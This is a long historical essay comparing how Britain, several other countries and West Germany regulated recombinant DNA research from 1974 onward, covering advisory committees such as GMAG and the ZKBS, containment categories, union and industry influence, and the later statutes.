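*Nature* printed the Berg letter on 19 July 1974. A week later the board that advised the British government on research funding announced a working party under Lord Ashby, a botanist. That month the Medical Research Council told its laboratory directors, in confidential letters, to stop the experiments that Berg's committee had questioned.

One reason for the speed was a smallpox outbreak that began in a London laboratory. In February 1973 a technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine fell ill after watching someone harvest the virus, and a hospital put her in an open ward with suspected meningitis. Two people visiting a neighbouring patient caught smallpox and died. According to Russell, doctors recognised the disease only after the technician's worried superior took a skin sample during visiting hours.

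*Risk and regulatory culture* (Huzair, 2020) argues that this outbreak and a wider reform of workplace safety led British officials to see recombinant DNA as a danger to laboratory staff, while Americans were discussing epidemics. It dates the first British discussions of regulating the technique to 1970, which is too early, because the committee appointed that year dealt with workplace safety in general and nobody had yet spliced a gene. The link with smallpox is better supported. Sir Robert Williams, a bacteriologist, sat on the working party on dangerous pathogens that followed the outbreak, then on Ashby's working party, and then chaired the group that wrote the British rules.

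Ashby's group finished in five months and published in January 1975, in time to influence Asilomar. It wanted the moratorium to be "no more than a pause". It recommended a central advisory service and a biological safety officer in each laboratory, but left the controls voluntary and did not rank experiments by risk. The group listed benefits and hazards without explaining how to weigh them against each other. It set germ warfare aside as outside its remit, although the remit covered "potential hazards" without exception. Up to this point Britain had proceeded much as the United States had, with a body that promoted research asking a few scientists whether the research was safe.

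Williams's group, appointed in August 1975, consulted trade unions and the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the employers' federation, as well as scientists. Its August 1976 report contained a code of practice with four categories of physical containment. Category I was stricter than the American P2, Category II roughly matched P3, Category III had no American equivalent, and Category IV matched P4. The code banned no experiments and gave only a few examples of which experiments belonged in which category. American biologists could look up the level for an experiment in the NIH Guidelines, but British biologists had to ask which category applied. Williams's group expected the answers to accumulate like case law.

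### Who sat on GMAG and how it worked

GMAG first met in December 1976. It had nineteen members: eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists, four representatives of the public interest, two representatives of management and a chairman, Sir Gordon Wolstenholme. According to GMAG's first report, which Teichmann quotes, the CBI nominated one of the management representatives and the university vice-chancellors nominated the other.

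Shirley Williams, the education secretary who appointed them, later explained that she had been wary of choosing too many scientists who did the work, because there were so few of them that they would in effect have regulated themselves. The NIH had accepted that arrangement when it filled thirteen of fourteen seats with scientists and physicians. The British outsiders were not fully independent either, because the ministry could remove them at will. After two years officials asked Jerome Ravetz, an active and sometimes critical public-interest member, to stand down, although he wanted to stay and two of his colleagues were keen to leave.

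Researchers sent the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) a description of each planned experiment. GMAG chose a containment category after considering the experiment, the laboratory's facilities, and the training of the people doing the work. A local safety committee at each institution monitored the laboratory day to day. An inspector from the Health and Safety Executive, which enforced the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, had to visit before any Category III or IV work could start.

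At first laboratories took part voluntarily. By mid-February 1978 GMAG had received 102 proposals from 27 centres, including industrial ones. It put 31 in the lowest category, 40 in Category II, 27 in Category III and four in Category IV. Making participation compulsory took longer because the Health and Safety Commission, which proposed regulations under the Act, had drafted an unworkably broad definition of genetic manipulation. Critics pointed out that it would cover making yoghurt and having children. The final regulations, in force from 1 August 1978, required everyone doing such experiments, including private firms and research students who were not employees, to notify both GMAG and the Executive.

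The law did not oblige anyone to follow GMAG's advice. But Taylor, who worked for the Executive as secretary to GMAG's successor, explains in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* that inspectors used GMAG's guidance as the standard for judging whether a laboratory was meeting its general duties under the Act. A laboratory that ignored the advice therefore risked prosecution, though it was unlikely to be caught. In January 1979 the Executive had three specialist inspectors for this work and no fixed programme of return visits.

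| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and physicians on the first central committee | 8 of 19 | 13 of 14 |
| Choice of containment level | GMAG judged each proposal | Researchers consulted published rules, and reviewers checked |
| Private firms | Had to notify from August 1978 | Complied voluntarily |
| Local oversight | Safety committee and safety officer | Biohazard committee, with more responsibility |
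| Inspection | Government inspectors | Mainly the institution itself |
| Main sanction | Prosecution | Loss of grants |
| Central committee's meetings | Closed | Open |

The last row favours the Americans. GMAG's members signed the Official Secrets Act, and the British geneticist Robert Pritchard complained in 1979 that the group reached decisions with "all the openness of a papal enclave". Its outside members could vote, but the meetings were private. In the United States, outsiders could watch a committee of scientists at work. The NIH later reserved at least a fifth of its committee's seats for people with knowledge of fields such as law, public health and public attitudes. Russell attributes this change to GMAG's success, although American critics had been asking for public participation since Asilomar.

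Britain also had a committee made up entirely of experts, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which dealt with known diseases. Its members were chosen to win the trust of laboratory workers. In February 1976 its inspector visited Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University. The laboratory had no airlock, shower or changing facilities, but the inspector accepted this because Bedson had a reputation as a careful virologist. In August 1978 a photographer who worked at the university caught smallpox and died, and Bedson took his own life. The government then added trade unionists to the group.

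The Birmingham case is strong evidence against relying on experts to check colleagues they respect, and it comes from the same country and years as GMAG. But it is only one failure, and Bedson was hurrying because the World Health Organization had told him its support would end after 1978. GMAG never faced a comparable test, because nobody is known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism.

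### Why the same advice produced different institutions

The 1974 Act explains much of the difference in legal force. It covered nearly every workplace, so British ministers could bind private firms by issuing regulations under it, whereas the Americans would have needed a new statute. Britain's success in regulating industry is weak evidence that British politicians were more willing to legislate on this technology, because they never had to pass a bill like the ones that failed in Congress.

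Union pressure explains much of the difference between the two countries in who made the decisions. One union, the Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs, had lobbied Williams's group for a central committee and for seats on it. The Labour government was receptive, and after the smallpox deaths a union could easily argue that laboratory workers needed a voice. The subject caused little public controversy outside the committee, and Parliament hardly discussed it until June 1978, when the MP Leo Abse submitted eleven questions.

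Russell thinks people trusted GMAG because the unions were on it, and so saw less need to campaign. That is plausible, but secrecy may have had the same effect by leaving campaigners with little information. Britain also had a more centralised government and no equivalent of the Cambridge city council's power to halt experiments. The two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most. The cases were also not independent, since Ashby's report influenced Asilomar, which in turn influenced Williams.

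Still, the comparison shows that the hazard itself did not determine how it was governed. It also shows that a government could put scientists in a minority and require companies to report their experiments without driving the research away, at least while the commercial stakes were low.

### The dispute over commercial secrecy

A firm that notified GMAG had to describe its experiment to nineteen people, some of whom had ties to its competitors. Companies feared that they would lose trade secrets, and that telling GMAG about an invention would count as publishing it and make it unpatentable. The Official Secrets Act did not reassure them, because it protected government property. The four trade unionists on GMAG respected the need for confidentiality but refused to sign any agreement that might stop them from warning their members of a danger.

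GMAG worked out a compromise and tried it for six months. A firm could ask the chairman to treat part of a proposal as sensitive. If he agreed, all members had to say whether other interests might affect their judgment. Members with a conflict left the discussion and did not see the papers, and those who stayed signed a promise of secrecy. GMAG also obtained an assurance that a submission would not count as publication under patent law.

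After a year, GMAG called the scheme "not ideal" but workable. MPs on the Commons science committee were unhappy that it created "first and second class members". Shirley Williams replied that probably no other country had gone as far in regulating private research in such a commercially important field.

Accounts differ on how much harm the withdrawals did. Teichmann writes that they often left the committee without experts. Russell notes that the procedure affected only a small number of proposals, and that the excluded members were likely to be people such as trade unionists, who would not have judged the technical details anyway. Russell had studied the parliamentary evidence closely, so "often" is probably too strong. Teichmann's concern was still valid, because some members worked for companies or advised them, and the scientists who best understood an industrial project were also the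 most likely to have such ties. As more biologists took money from industry, a committee with strict rules on conflicts of interest would struggle to find members who could judge the proposals.

The Americans largely avoided this problem by not requiring firms to submit anything. British drug manufacturers complained that they alone had to disclose their plans, and wanted the Health and Safety Executive to take over GMAG's technical work. But their trade association and the chemical company ICI acknowledged that GMAG answered quickly.

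### Brenner's risk scheme

The original American and British rules set containment largely by how closely the DNA's donor was related to humans. This was a crude test, since a monkey gene might be harmless and a bacterial one might make a toxin. In November 1978 GMAG published an alternative in *Nature*, based on an idea of Brenner's, and invited comments.

Brenner's method follows the steps by which an engineered organism could hurt someone, and asks for a probability at each:

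- Access is the chance that the organism escapes, enters a human body and reaches tissue it could affect.
- Expression is the chance that the inserted gene actually produces its protein there.
- Damage is the chance that the protein then harms the body.

Harm requires access, expression and damage, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of access is one in a million, and that expression and damage are each one in a thousand. The combined risk is one in a trillion. If the biologist engineers the bacterium so that it is certain to make the protein, the risk rises a thousandfold, to one in a billion. GMAG asked only for approximate orders of magnitude, which its technical panel would check before it set the containment.

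The method lowered the requirements for many academic experiments, in which biologists wanted copies of a gene but did not need it to produce a protein. It could have raised them for industry, which usually wanted the protein, but it did not always do so. By the early 1980s Britain allowed the production of insulin and interferon at a lower level of containment than the United States did, according to *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, a survey for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (1984).

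But nobody knew the probabilities. *Nature* reported that different people gave the same experiment very different figures, although they ranked experiments in much the same order. The scheme could therefore show which of two experiments was riskier but not whether either was safe enough. Francis Rolleston, who regulated this research in Canada, argued that scientists should estimate the risk and the containment that would reduce it, while the public should help decide how much risk was acceptable.

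GMAG hoped that the rest of Europe would prefer Brenner's scheme to the NIH's rules. Huzair records that the CBI and EMBO rejected it and that other European countries were unenthusiastic. The CBI wanted British firms to have the same rules as American ones. EMBO probably had a similar reason, since a separate British method would have undercut its advice that western Europe should follow the revised NIH Guidelines. EMBO also wanted simpler rules, and the scheme required a fresh calculation for each new kind of experiment. Neither objection shows that Brenner's reasoning was wrong.

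Britain adopted a modified form of the scheme anyway. It remained in use for many years, but the University of York now tells its researchers not to use it because it often failed to indicate the right containment, especially for more complex modifications.

### Competition or new evidence?

Both countries relaxed their rules heavily between 1978 and the early 1980s. In *Molecular Politics*, Wright (1994) used archives, government records and interviews with scientists, executives and trade unionists to compare how they did so. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) summarises her thesis that social interests, rather than the solution of the technical problems, determined the outcome. She argues that the science remained too uncertain throughout the period to have dictated any particular policy.

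In her account, the main change was commercial investment. In 1977 researchers first made bacteria produce a human hormone, somatostatin, and multinational companies and venture capitalists began to invest. Once American scientists had defeated the bills in Congress, they and industry pressed for looser controls. In Britain the unions kept policy separate from American policy until 1978, when the fear of falling behind the Americans prevailed. William Henderson, who became GMAG's chairman in January 1979, promised researchers fewer delays and refused to wait, as Wolstenholme had tended to, while union members consulted their constituents. By March, GMAG's criteria for classifying experiments were very close to the NIH's.

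Several details support her. When the NIH proposed its 1978 revision, it pointed out that other countries allowed some experiments that America banned but, Russell notes, did not mention countries with stricter rules. In 1980 Lord Avebury told the House of Lords that companies would move their research to wherever the rules were "least onerous", and the government accepted the point (Hansard, 1980). Meanwhile, Britain's main scientific bodies were asking the government to spend about £10 million on biotechnology over five years.

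The opposing argument is that the danger turned out to be smaller than first thought. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence of harm to people or the environment, and reported that formal studies had lowered estimates of the risk. Biologists had also learned that animal genes work differently from bacterial ones, so an animal gene is much less likely to switch on by accident inside *E. coli*. Taylor, from the regulator's side, describes the relaxation as calm consideration in the light of experience.

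This is convincing about the hazard but does not fully explain the decisions. Years without an accident are limited evidence when few experiments were designed to look for one. Sheldon Krimsky, a non-scientist on the NIH's committee, later examined how scientists used the 1977 Falmouth meeting. The meeting had not settled whether K-12 could pass new genes to ordinary gut bacteria, but the chairman's widely circulated letter gave the impression that K-12 could not be a hazard. In 1979 the NIH's committee voted to exempt most K-12 experiments. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, objected that much of the evidence came from deliberately weakened strains, and that the NIH had already used it to justify the previous relaxation. The NIH's director refused the exemption but lowered the containment levels.

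The most likely explanation is that new evidence made it reasonable to relax the rules and commercial competition sped up the change. Comparing Britain with the United States cannot cleanly separate the two causes, because the findings and the commercial pressure reached both countries at about the same time. The comparison does suggest a limit to Wright's argument. British firms got looser containment rules but still had a legal duty to notify. If commercial interests had decided everything, that duty would presumably have gone too, since American firms had nothing like it. However, companies may not have fought hard over it, because notifying an experiment cost much less than building a sealed laboratory.

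### What became of GMAG

On 18 January 1984 a junior education minister, Peter Brooke, announced that the government would abolish GMAG. He said in a written answer (Hansard, *Genetic manipulation advisory group*) that the physical hazards were real but smaller than people had feared, and that the growing use of large-scale industrial processes called for different advice. A new Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation would report to the Health and Safety Commission once the terms of GMAG's members expired at the end of February.

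Sir Robert Williams was the new committee's first chairman. The committee kept seats for employers, employees, and scientific and medical experts, but no longer included representatives of the public interest. The law, meanwhile, became broader. The 1978 regulations had covered only the making of engineered organisms. New regulations in 1989 also covered their use in industry and release into the environment, and made risk assessments and local safety committees compulsory.

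## Countries that kept expert committees without a special law: France, Switzerland, Japan, Australia and the Netherlands

France, Switzerland, Japan, Australia and the Netherlands, like Britain, had expert committees but passed no special law on recombinant DNA in the 1970s or 1980s. In each of the five, scientists either set up the first committee or asked for one. The committees' later influence varied widely, and the Dutch government ignored its committee's advice for a time.

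The laboratory counts in this table are Russell's for 1980, and the committees are those of the late 1970s.

| | Laboratories | Central committee | What backed its rules | First special statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12 | 14 experts, plus 4 observers for unions and technicians | Agreement with the main research institutes | 1992 |
| Switzerland | 18 | Experts from science, government and industry | Voluntary register | 2003 |
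| Japan | 35 | 27 members, 3 of them for the public interest | Ministry guidelines and research funding | 2003 |
| Australia | 16 | 8 scientists | Peer pressure and research grants | 2000 |
| Netherlands | 7 | 14 scientists | "Gentleman's agreement", then research grants | None before the European directives of 1990 |

### France

In June 1974, a month before the Berg letter appeared, the biologist Philippe Kourilsky applied for a grant from the National Centre for Scientific Research, France's main public research body. The second half of his project used recombinant DNA. The letter was out by the time the centre decided, so the centre gave him the money but advised him orally not to use it for recombinant DNA work.

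Kourilsky then contacted the ten or so other French scientists likely to want to use the technique. Together they wrote to the head of the government's research agency, the Délégation Générale à la Recherche Scientifique et Technique (DGRST), asking for some form of control. The French representatives at EMBO made a similar request, and the agency soon asked about twenty people to form a committee. The biologists had a practical reason to want one, because informal advice had discouraged an experiment and no one had clear authority to say when it could go ahead.

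The French press covered the subject noisily and, in Kourilsky's opinion, ignorantly. When he lectured on Asilomar at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, more than 400 people came, about a hundred of them from outside. Younger and older scientists at the institute disagreed over whether to do the experiments. In an unofficial vote, about 30% of the molecular biology department opposed building a special room for them. A wider poll that included technicians and junior scientists found 80% against. The committee that ran the department went ahead with the room anyway.

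These two figures come from different groups of people, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind. Some opponents may also have been thinking about money, because the institute was worried about its finances. But the gap is so wide that support for the research was probably concentrated among the senior scientists who would direct it. British unions had seats on GMAG, but technicians at the Pasteur Institute could only give an opinion, which the department's managers could ignore.

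The DGRST regulated experiments through a contract, while other countries used grant conditions or law. Under this "convention", the main research institutions agreed to submit every genetic manipulation experiment their staff planned to a central committee. In June 1975 the committee became permanent and had two parts. A Control Commission of fourteen experts met monthly to review proposals and recommend precautions, with four observers representing trade unions and technicians. An Ethical Review Group was to consider philosophical, legal and moral questions, which most countries' committees did not address.

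The ethics group had little to do. It considered only cases the Control Commission passed on, so the Commission's technical experts decided which experiments raised an ethical question. John Tooze of EMBO described the group's members as "mandarins". The Control Commission itself considered only about fifty proposals in its first two years, far fewer than GMAG.

Kourilsky and a colleague, G. Bernardi, drafted the guidelines that France adopted in December 1977. Kourilsky, whose grant had started the discussion, thus helped write the rules for everyone else, much as Berg had in California. Russell's account of the public debate also relies heavily on Kourilsky, including for the claim that journalists calmed down as they learned the technical details.

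It is unclear how far the French system covered private firms. Russell writes that the convention covered industry in effect, so nobody felt a need for legislation. *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, the American survey for Congress, found that the French guidelines technically applied only to government-funded research. Both could be right if companies chose to cooperate, but then the commission had no power over a company that refused.

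### Switzerland

Swiss researchers working with recombinant DNA answered to almost nobody outside their own profession. In mid-1975 the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences created a Commission on Experimental Genetics, whose first members were all experts from science, government and industry. It recommended following the NIH Guidelines and setting up a voluntary register of people working with recombinant DNA. A circular went to all researchers, and the commission held that researchers bore the main responsibility for safety.

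The Swiss Society for Cellular and Molecular Biology debated the guidelines at its annual conference in April 1977 and accepted them overwhelmingly. Some speakers wanted the guidelines to be legally binding and the public to take part in decisions. The constitution made a binding law difficult because it left public health to the twenty-five cantons, not the federal government. Defenders of the voluntary system suggested that the federal law on epidemics already covered infections among laboratory staff and that the authorities could easily extend it to the environment.

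By 1980 the commission included specialists in antibiotics, an industry representative, and assessors from government departments, but it still had no seats for trade unions or the general public. Switzerland had adopted the American rules and given its scientists most of the authority over them that American scientists had, which makes it the clearest case of adoption among the five countries. Supervision was lighter in Switzerland than in the United States, where grant reviewers checked containment.

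The Swiss guidelines covered all research, whoever funded it, and let companies move from the laboratory to larger volumes without special approval. Voluntary rules can easily have wide coverage because companies lose little by accepting them. Swiss scientists probably kept control because companies liked an arrangement that gave them a seat on the commission and did not interfere with production. A low industry stake cannot explain it, since Switzerland already had large drug companies.

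### Japan

Japan had more laboratories using the technique than any country except the United States and Britain. Newspapers and journals covered the Berg letter widely, and the geneticist Y. Tazima reported that lay readers were hostile to the research. The Genetics Society of Japan discussed the letter at its annual meeting on 9 September 1974, then asked the Science Council of Japan, which represented the country's scientists, to study the matter. A Committee on Plasmid Research was formed in early 1975.

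The committee wanted a steering committee to apply safety standards based on the American and British ones. Government agencies would withhold money from an experiment until the steering committee had ruled on its safety. The government would help pay for safety equipment and build a high-containment laboratory. The committee also proposed a council of experts and non-experts to advise the steering committee.

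The Science Council went further and set up a special committee on science and society. For recombinant DNA, it applied three principles it had already laid down for nuclear energy: independence, democracy and openness to public scrutiny. The Japanese scientists chose a precedent that had been political from the start, while scientists elsewhere had mostly tried to limit the discussion to laboratory safety.

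It is harder to show that the principles changed who made the decisions. By 1980 the steering committee and its advisory group together had 27 members. Seven worked with recombinant DNA, seven were scientists from other fields, six were specialists in medicine and biohazards, two were lawyers, two were experts on physical containment and three represented the public interest. People who used the technique were a minority, as on GMAG, but experts of some kind held nearly all the seats.

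In Japan, civil servants had a larger part than in Switzerland or Australia. Eight ministries formed a study group to produce guidelines that would cover industry, and Japan sent large delegations abroad to see how other countries controlled recombinant DNA research. In 1979 the education ministry issued the final rules for universities, and the Science and Technology Agency issued those for other laboratories. Nagai, Nukaga and colleagues (2009), in *Self-regulation of recombinant DNA technology in Japan in the 1970s*, find that molecular biologists and geneticists played a key role in writing the rules with government officials. Because ministries issued the rules, the system is better described as an adaptation than as self-regulation, the term the paper uses.

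These guidelines were unusually strict with industry. A company that wanted to grow engineered cells in more than 20 litres needed government permission, which was hard to get, and only six companies had it by about 1983. The rules also severely limited which organisms a biologist could use as hosts. According to the American survey, this restriction might prevent some commercially promising research altogether. The guidelines formally bound only government-funded laboratories, but companies complied too, according to the survey because they believed it was in their interest. They may also have been reluctant to defy ministries whose approval they needed for other things.

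### Australia

The Australian Academy of Science set up an ad hoc committee after the Berg letter, and two of its members went to Asilomar. In 1975 the academy replaced it with a standing committee of eight members, all scientists, four of whom had particular expertise in the field. The committee wrote the guidelines and reviewed experiments in advance, as GMAG later did.

The Australians took physical containment from the British code and biological containment from the American one. They did not pick the weaker parts of each, which the European Science Foundation had feared would happen. The committee also deferred a group of experiments that it thought too dangerous.

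Compliance was voluntary. The argument was that so few Australians would use the technique that everyone would know who they were, and pressure from colleagues would be enough. Grant agencies gave some support by requiring applicants to follow the guidelines. Peer pressure could plausibly work among sixteen laboratories, where a biologist who ignored the committee would soon meet its members again as referees or employers. But colleagues enforce only what they believe, so peer pressure gives no protection if the whole group underestimates a danger.

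The main challenge came from the University of Melbourne Assembly, a university body that also reported on honours courses and animal experiments. After an inquiry of about two years, it published a report in March 1979 that called for a halt to recombinant DNA work and a national discussion of the ethical and social questions. The report also criticised the voluntary guidelines and the lack of legal control. Researchers in the field dismissed the report.

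The academy's committee answered with a book, *Recombinant DNA: An Australian Perspective* (1980). By then the academy hoped to hand monitoring over to the government, and it had relaxed the guidelines in line with the American and British revisions. The federal Department of Science took over the committee's work, but scientists still ran it. Hindmarsh argues in *Edging Towards BioUtopia* (2008) that the academy wrote its book to discredit the Melbourne report, and that the move into government gave the same scientists political legitimacy.

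Hindmarsh is a committed critic of genetic engineering, and he gives the scientists little credit for good faith. A learned academy might just have wanted a ministry to take over an expensive and thankless job. But his evidence on membership is strong and agrees with Russell's. He can think of only one person on the technical committees over three decades who might count as a lay member, Phillip Toyne of the Australian Conservation Foundation, and Toyne was there as an expert on environmental impact.

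The Melbourne Assembly had nobody to carry out its recommendation, whereas the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a city council to do so. The scientists could therefore respond to the Assembly's recommendation with just a book.

### The Netherlands

Dutch scientists started much as Australian ones did. After Asilomar, the Royal Academy of Science set up an ad hoc committee, which in August 1975 advised the science minister to create a permanent one. A Commission in Charge of the Control over Genetic Engineering, made up mostly of scientists, began work early in 1976. Its job was to survey Dutch research and advise the laboratories and the government.

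In March 1977 the commission proposed adopting the British guidelines with some American elements, and called for at least one high-containment laboratory. It also proposed that a body of scientists, officials and "representatives of society" register every experiment, certify the containment it needed and punish violations. Another committee would consider ethical and social issues and whether to legislate. The scientists were therefore offering to share their authority, on terms much closer to Britain's than to Switzerland's.

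The offer didn't settle the dispute. Trade unions and left-wing parties lobbied the government, which disregarded the recommendations and asked researchers for "the greatest possible restraint". Nobody knew exactly what this permitted, and the system depended entirely on a "gentleman's agreement". Newspapers followed the dispute closely.

According to Russell, Dutch biologists got around the restriction by doing nearly all their recombinant DNA work in foreign laboratories or with molecules that others had made and purified abroad. This reduced whatever risk the bacteria posed to Dutch technicians and people living nearby, but moved the rest to countries with more permissive committees. It may also have made the restriction easier for the government to maintain, because the scientists could keep publishing. A country with no permissive neighbours would have faced a harder choice between restricting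 the work and letting its scientists publish.

The pressure eased after a change of government, at least for experiments at the two lowest containment levels. The Netherlands then introduced the American guidelines, which the national research-funding organisation could enforce by withholding grants. A Site Inspection Commission monitored the laboratories. A committee with members from industry and trade unions was due to replace the central committee of fourteen scientists. The controversy still continued in 1981, when seven laboratories were working under guidelines that Russell thought were probably the toughest in the world, and industry was unhappy about them.

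The Netherlands first resisted scientist-led governance and then adapted it. Its scientists lost control for several years even though no statute was passed, because they depended on state funding and a minister's request was enough to stop their research.

### Why opposition stopped work in only one country

All five countries had critics. Pasteur staff voted against the laboratory, some Swiss biologists wanted binding rules, Japanese readers were hostile, and the Melbourne Assembly asked for a halt, but none of these four groups took control away from the experts. The Dutch critics succeeded because unions and parties could press ministers, who could press laboratories.

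Distrust could therefore defeat an expert committee only if an organisation turned it into a government decision. However, the Netherlands is only one case, and it had so few laboratories that the government had little to lose by being cautious. Ministers in Japan, which had five times as many laboratories, might have hesitated longer before asking scientists to stop.

Countries without a special law also did not necessarily have looser rules. Japan and the Netherlands had some of the most restrictive guidelines anywhere, while Britain, which could prosecute offenders, was more lenient than the United States about making insulin. A ministry can impose strict rules through guidelines if laboratories and companies expect to need its goodwill. According to the American survey, however, written rules abroad might differ widely from what officials enforced. The survey found no publicised case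 of a private laboratory breaking the American, Japanese or French guidelines, but this is weak evidence of compliance because few outsiders were in a position to notice a violation.

### What brought the statutes

All these countries eventually passed laws, mostly because of crops, food and international obligations. The European directives of 1990 bound both France and the Netherlands. France passed its law on genetically modified organisms in July 1992 to carry them out, not in response to a laboratory accident.

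Switzerland was outside the European Community and had more freedom to wait. Opposition to genetic engineering grew there in the 1990s and led to a national vote in 1998 on a proposal for severe restrictions, which two-thirds of voters rejected. Mark Cantley and Patrice Laget credit a two-year public education campaign by scientists in *European Responses to Biotechnology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2001). They wrote as European officials who wanted the technology to succeed, and the result alone does not show how many people the campaign persuaded. It also does not show that voters endorsed the old voluntary system, since they were only asked about a near-ban. Parliament passed a Gene Technology Act in March 2003, after years of dispute over the same question.

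Japan's ministries relied on guidelines until 2003, when the country needed a statute to join the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the movement of living modified organisms between countries. The industry ministry had issued guidelines for factories in 1986, and the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries issued a set for farming, fisheries and food as late as April 2000. The statute's stated purpose is to protect biological diversity, but it also applies to laboratory work. Kyoto University's safety regulations require recombinant DNA experiments to comply with it.

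Australia is the best documented case, though accounts differ on why it adopted a law. Sue Meek, who ran the new system as Gene Technology Regulator, told the trade magazine BioSpectrum that the uses of the technology were changing very fast and the government needed legal powers to monitor them and punish breaches. The Australian Senate committee that examined the bill in 2000 put more weight on distrust in its report, *A Cautionary Tale: Fish Don't Lay Tomatoes*. Witnesses repeatedly told the committee that industry and researchers could not be relied on to judge their own risks rigorously. Official assurances about DDT and about British beef during the mad cow crisis had made people sceptical, and they worried more about modified food than about medicines. The committee also noted that the critics included many qualified scientists.

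Hindmarsh also reports that when the expert committees began to consider releasing engineered organisms into the environment in the mid-1980s, their members admitted they lacked the expertise to assess the ecological effects. He says the system still kept ecologists at the margins. Molecular biologists could reasonably claim to know most about a bacterium in a sealed laboratory, but not about a crop in a field, so the case for leaving decisions about field releases to them was weaker. Government documents he obtained show that in the early 1990s officials and their allies saw trust in the regulatory process as the best way to win public acceptance, but they tried to build that trust without opening the process to the public.

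The *Gene Technology Act 2000* took effect on 21 June 2001. It created offences and bound the government's own laboratories. The states and territories joined through an agreement and matching laws, so Australia overcame a federal obstacle much like the one that had discouraged the Swiss in 1977. The Senate committee had wanted a statutory authority in charge, but the final system has a single official, the Regulator. A technical committee and an ethics and community committee advise on request, according to *20 Years of Legislation* (2022), written partly by the Regulator's staff.

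Hindmarsh argues that the same network of scientists, officials and companies kept most of its influence after the Act. The new system preserved some of their work. Institutional biosafety committees still review experiments, and the *Gene Technology Regulations 2001* carried over exemptions from the voluntary system, some dating from the late 1970s.

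## Countries where a statute replaced the scientists' rules: West Germany, Denmark and the European Community

West Germany gave up on a special law on genetic engineering in 1981 but passed a similar one in 1990, after a long domestic dispute in which an insulin factory became the main test case. The same central committee advised on safety throughout, and many of the same scientists and firms took part in both disputes, which makes it easier to see what changed between them. Denmark had already legislated in 1986. The European Community failed to agree on binding rules around 1980, but in 1990 it required all twelve members to pass laws.

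### A committee of scientists for West Germany

In April 1976 Reimar Lüst, the president of the Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's leading research institutes, asked four biologists to advise him on recombinant DNA. According to *Gentechnik und die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (von Schwerin, Klassen and Brandt, 2023), a history drawn from the society's archives, some in the society hoped this commission would settle safety questions internally and keep outsiders from influencing the research. One of the four, Heinz Schaller of Heidelberg, doubted that the country needed another commission besides the one at the German Research Foundation, the main funder of university science.

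In October 1976 the Max Planck commission recommended following the NIH Guidelines, which were easier on researchers than the British code, until Europe agreed on its own system. The foundation's commission was inclined to let each grant-holder choose between the two sets of rules. Few people outside science were following the question, and some biologists preferred it that way. Friedrich Cramer, a Max Planck director, said in a 1977 magazine discussion that such matters called for facts and not emotions, and that German citizens were not capable of this.

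The federal government approved national guidelines in February 1978. The foundation's commission and an expert group at the research ministry had each prepared part of the text, which combined American and British rules. Every project needed a leader and a safety officer. Laboratories also had to monitor their workers' health and, as Teichmann notes, keep samples of their blood serum for at least two years after they left. The guidelines bound only federally funded projects, so they did not cover private firms or university research funded by the individual states.

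The guidelines also created the Central Commission for Biological Safety (ZKBS in German). Of its twelve members, four worked with recombinant DNA, four knew about laboratory safety from fields such as microbiology and hygiene, and four came from interested organisations such as trade unions, industry and research funders.

Accounts differ on what kind of body the ZKBS was. Teichmann describes it as a cross-section of society, like Britain's GMAG. Von Schwerin and colleagues call it a kind of scientific peer-review group on the American model. Its membership fits their view better, because scientists held eight of the twelve seats and could outvote everyone else, which they could not do on GMAG. Two Max Planck directors sat on the first ZKBS. One of them, the virologist Peter Hans Hofschneider, had attended Asilomar and served on the ministry's expert group. In 1978 he also helped found Biogen,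 a company that planned to make the antiviral protein interferon with engineered bacteria. At least one of the people applying the rules therefore had a commercial interest in them from the beginning.

### How scientists and industry stopped a law

In July 1978, five months after the guidelines, the research ministry sent out a draft Gene Technology Act. It would have covered everyone and allowed prison sentences of up to five years for some violations. Hofschneider complained that, in an extreme case, it would let the authorities search, day or night, any laboratory that held a single living bacterium.

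The ministry had more than one reason to want a law. Its new minister, Volker Hauff, considered the risks of genetic research comparable to those of nuclear energy. In *Technological innovation in a corporatist state*, Jasanoff (1985) gives more weight to the unions, which wanted protection for workers wherever they were employed and had great influence with the Social Democratic government. These explanations are compatible, since a minister who already feared the technology would have found the unions' demand easy to accept.

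Biologists tried to reassure parliament at a public hearing that October. They testified that normal genetic engineering was less risky than routine work in a laboratory that tests samples for unknown germs. Hofschneider compared the laboratory strain of *E. coli* to domestic pigs and its wild relatives to wild boars. An observer from the German Research Foundation noted that the members of parliament accepted the arguments but still felt uneasy. They thought of thalidomide, the drug that had caused birth defects, and found some of the comparisons trivialising.

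The ministry revised its bill in February 1979, and the Max Planck Society rejected it in May. Lüst argued that the field was too new for anyone to assess its dangers precisely, so a law had no adequate scientific basis. He also argued that the bill would restrict the freedom of research guaranteed by the German constitution, and that being the first country with such a law might put West Germany at a competitive disadvantage. The ZKBS also opposed the bill. Thomas Trautner, the other Max Planck director on the commission, warned Lüst that a law would mark the whole field as dangerous for the foreseeable future.

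The argument from uncertainty was weak. Nobody could assess the dangers precisely in 1975 either, and biologists treated that as a reason for caution. The society's scientists were also saying that the dangers were purely hypothetical, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could yet assess them. Rudolf Bernhardt, who directed the society's institute for international law, doubted that a law was necessary yet, but told Lüst that guidelines would not be enough unless industry accepted them voluntarily. He also warned against giving the impression that interested parties were blocking the bill because it might make their work harder.

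The government and industry solved Bernhardt's problem through what Jasanoff calls corporatism, in which a government settles policy by bargaining with a few large, recognised organisations. The drug manufacturers' trade association used the threat of a law to persuade its members to follow the guidelines, and the state governments extended the guidelines to their universities. The unions then had less reason to insist on a statute, because private and university laboratories were both covered by agreement. A three-day hearing in September 1979, with more than forty German and foreign experts, produced many objections to the bill. Hauff left the ministry in 1980, and in July 1981 the ministry announced that it saw no need for legislation.

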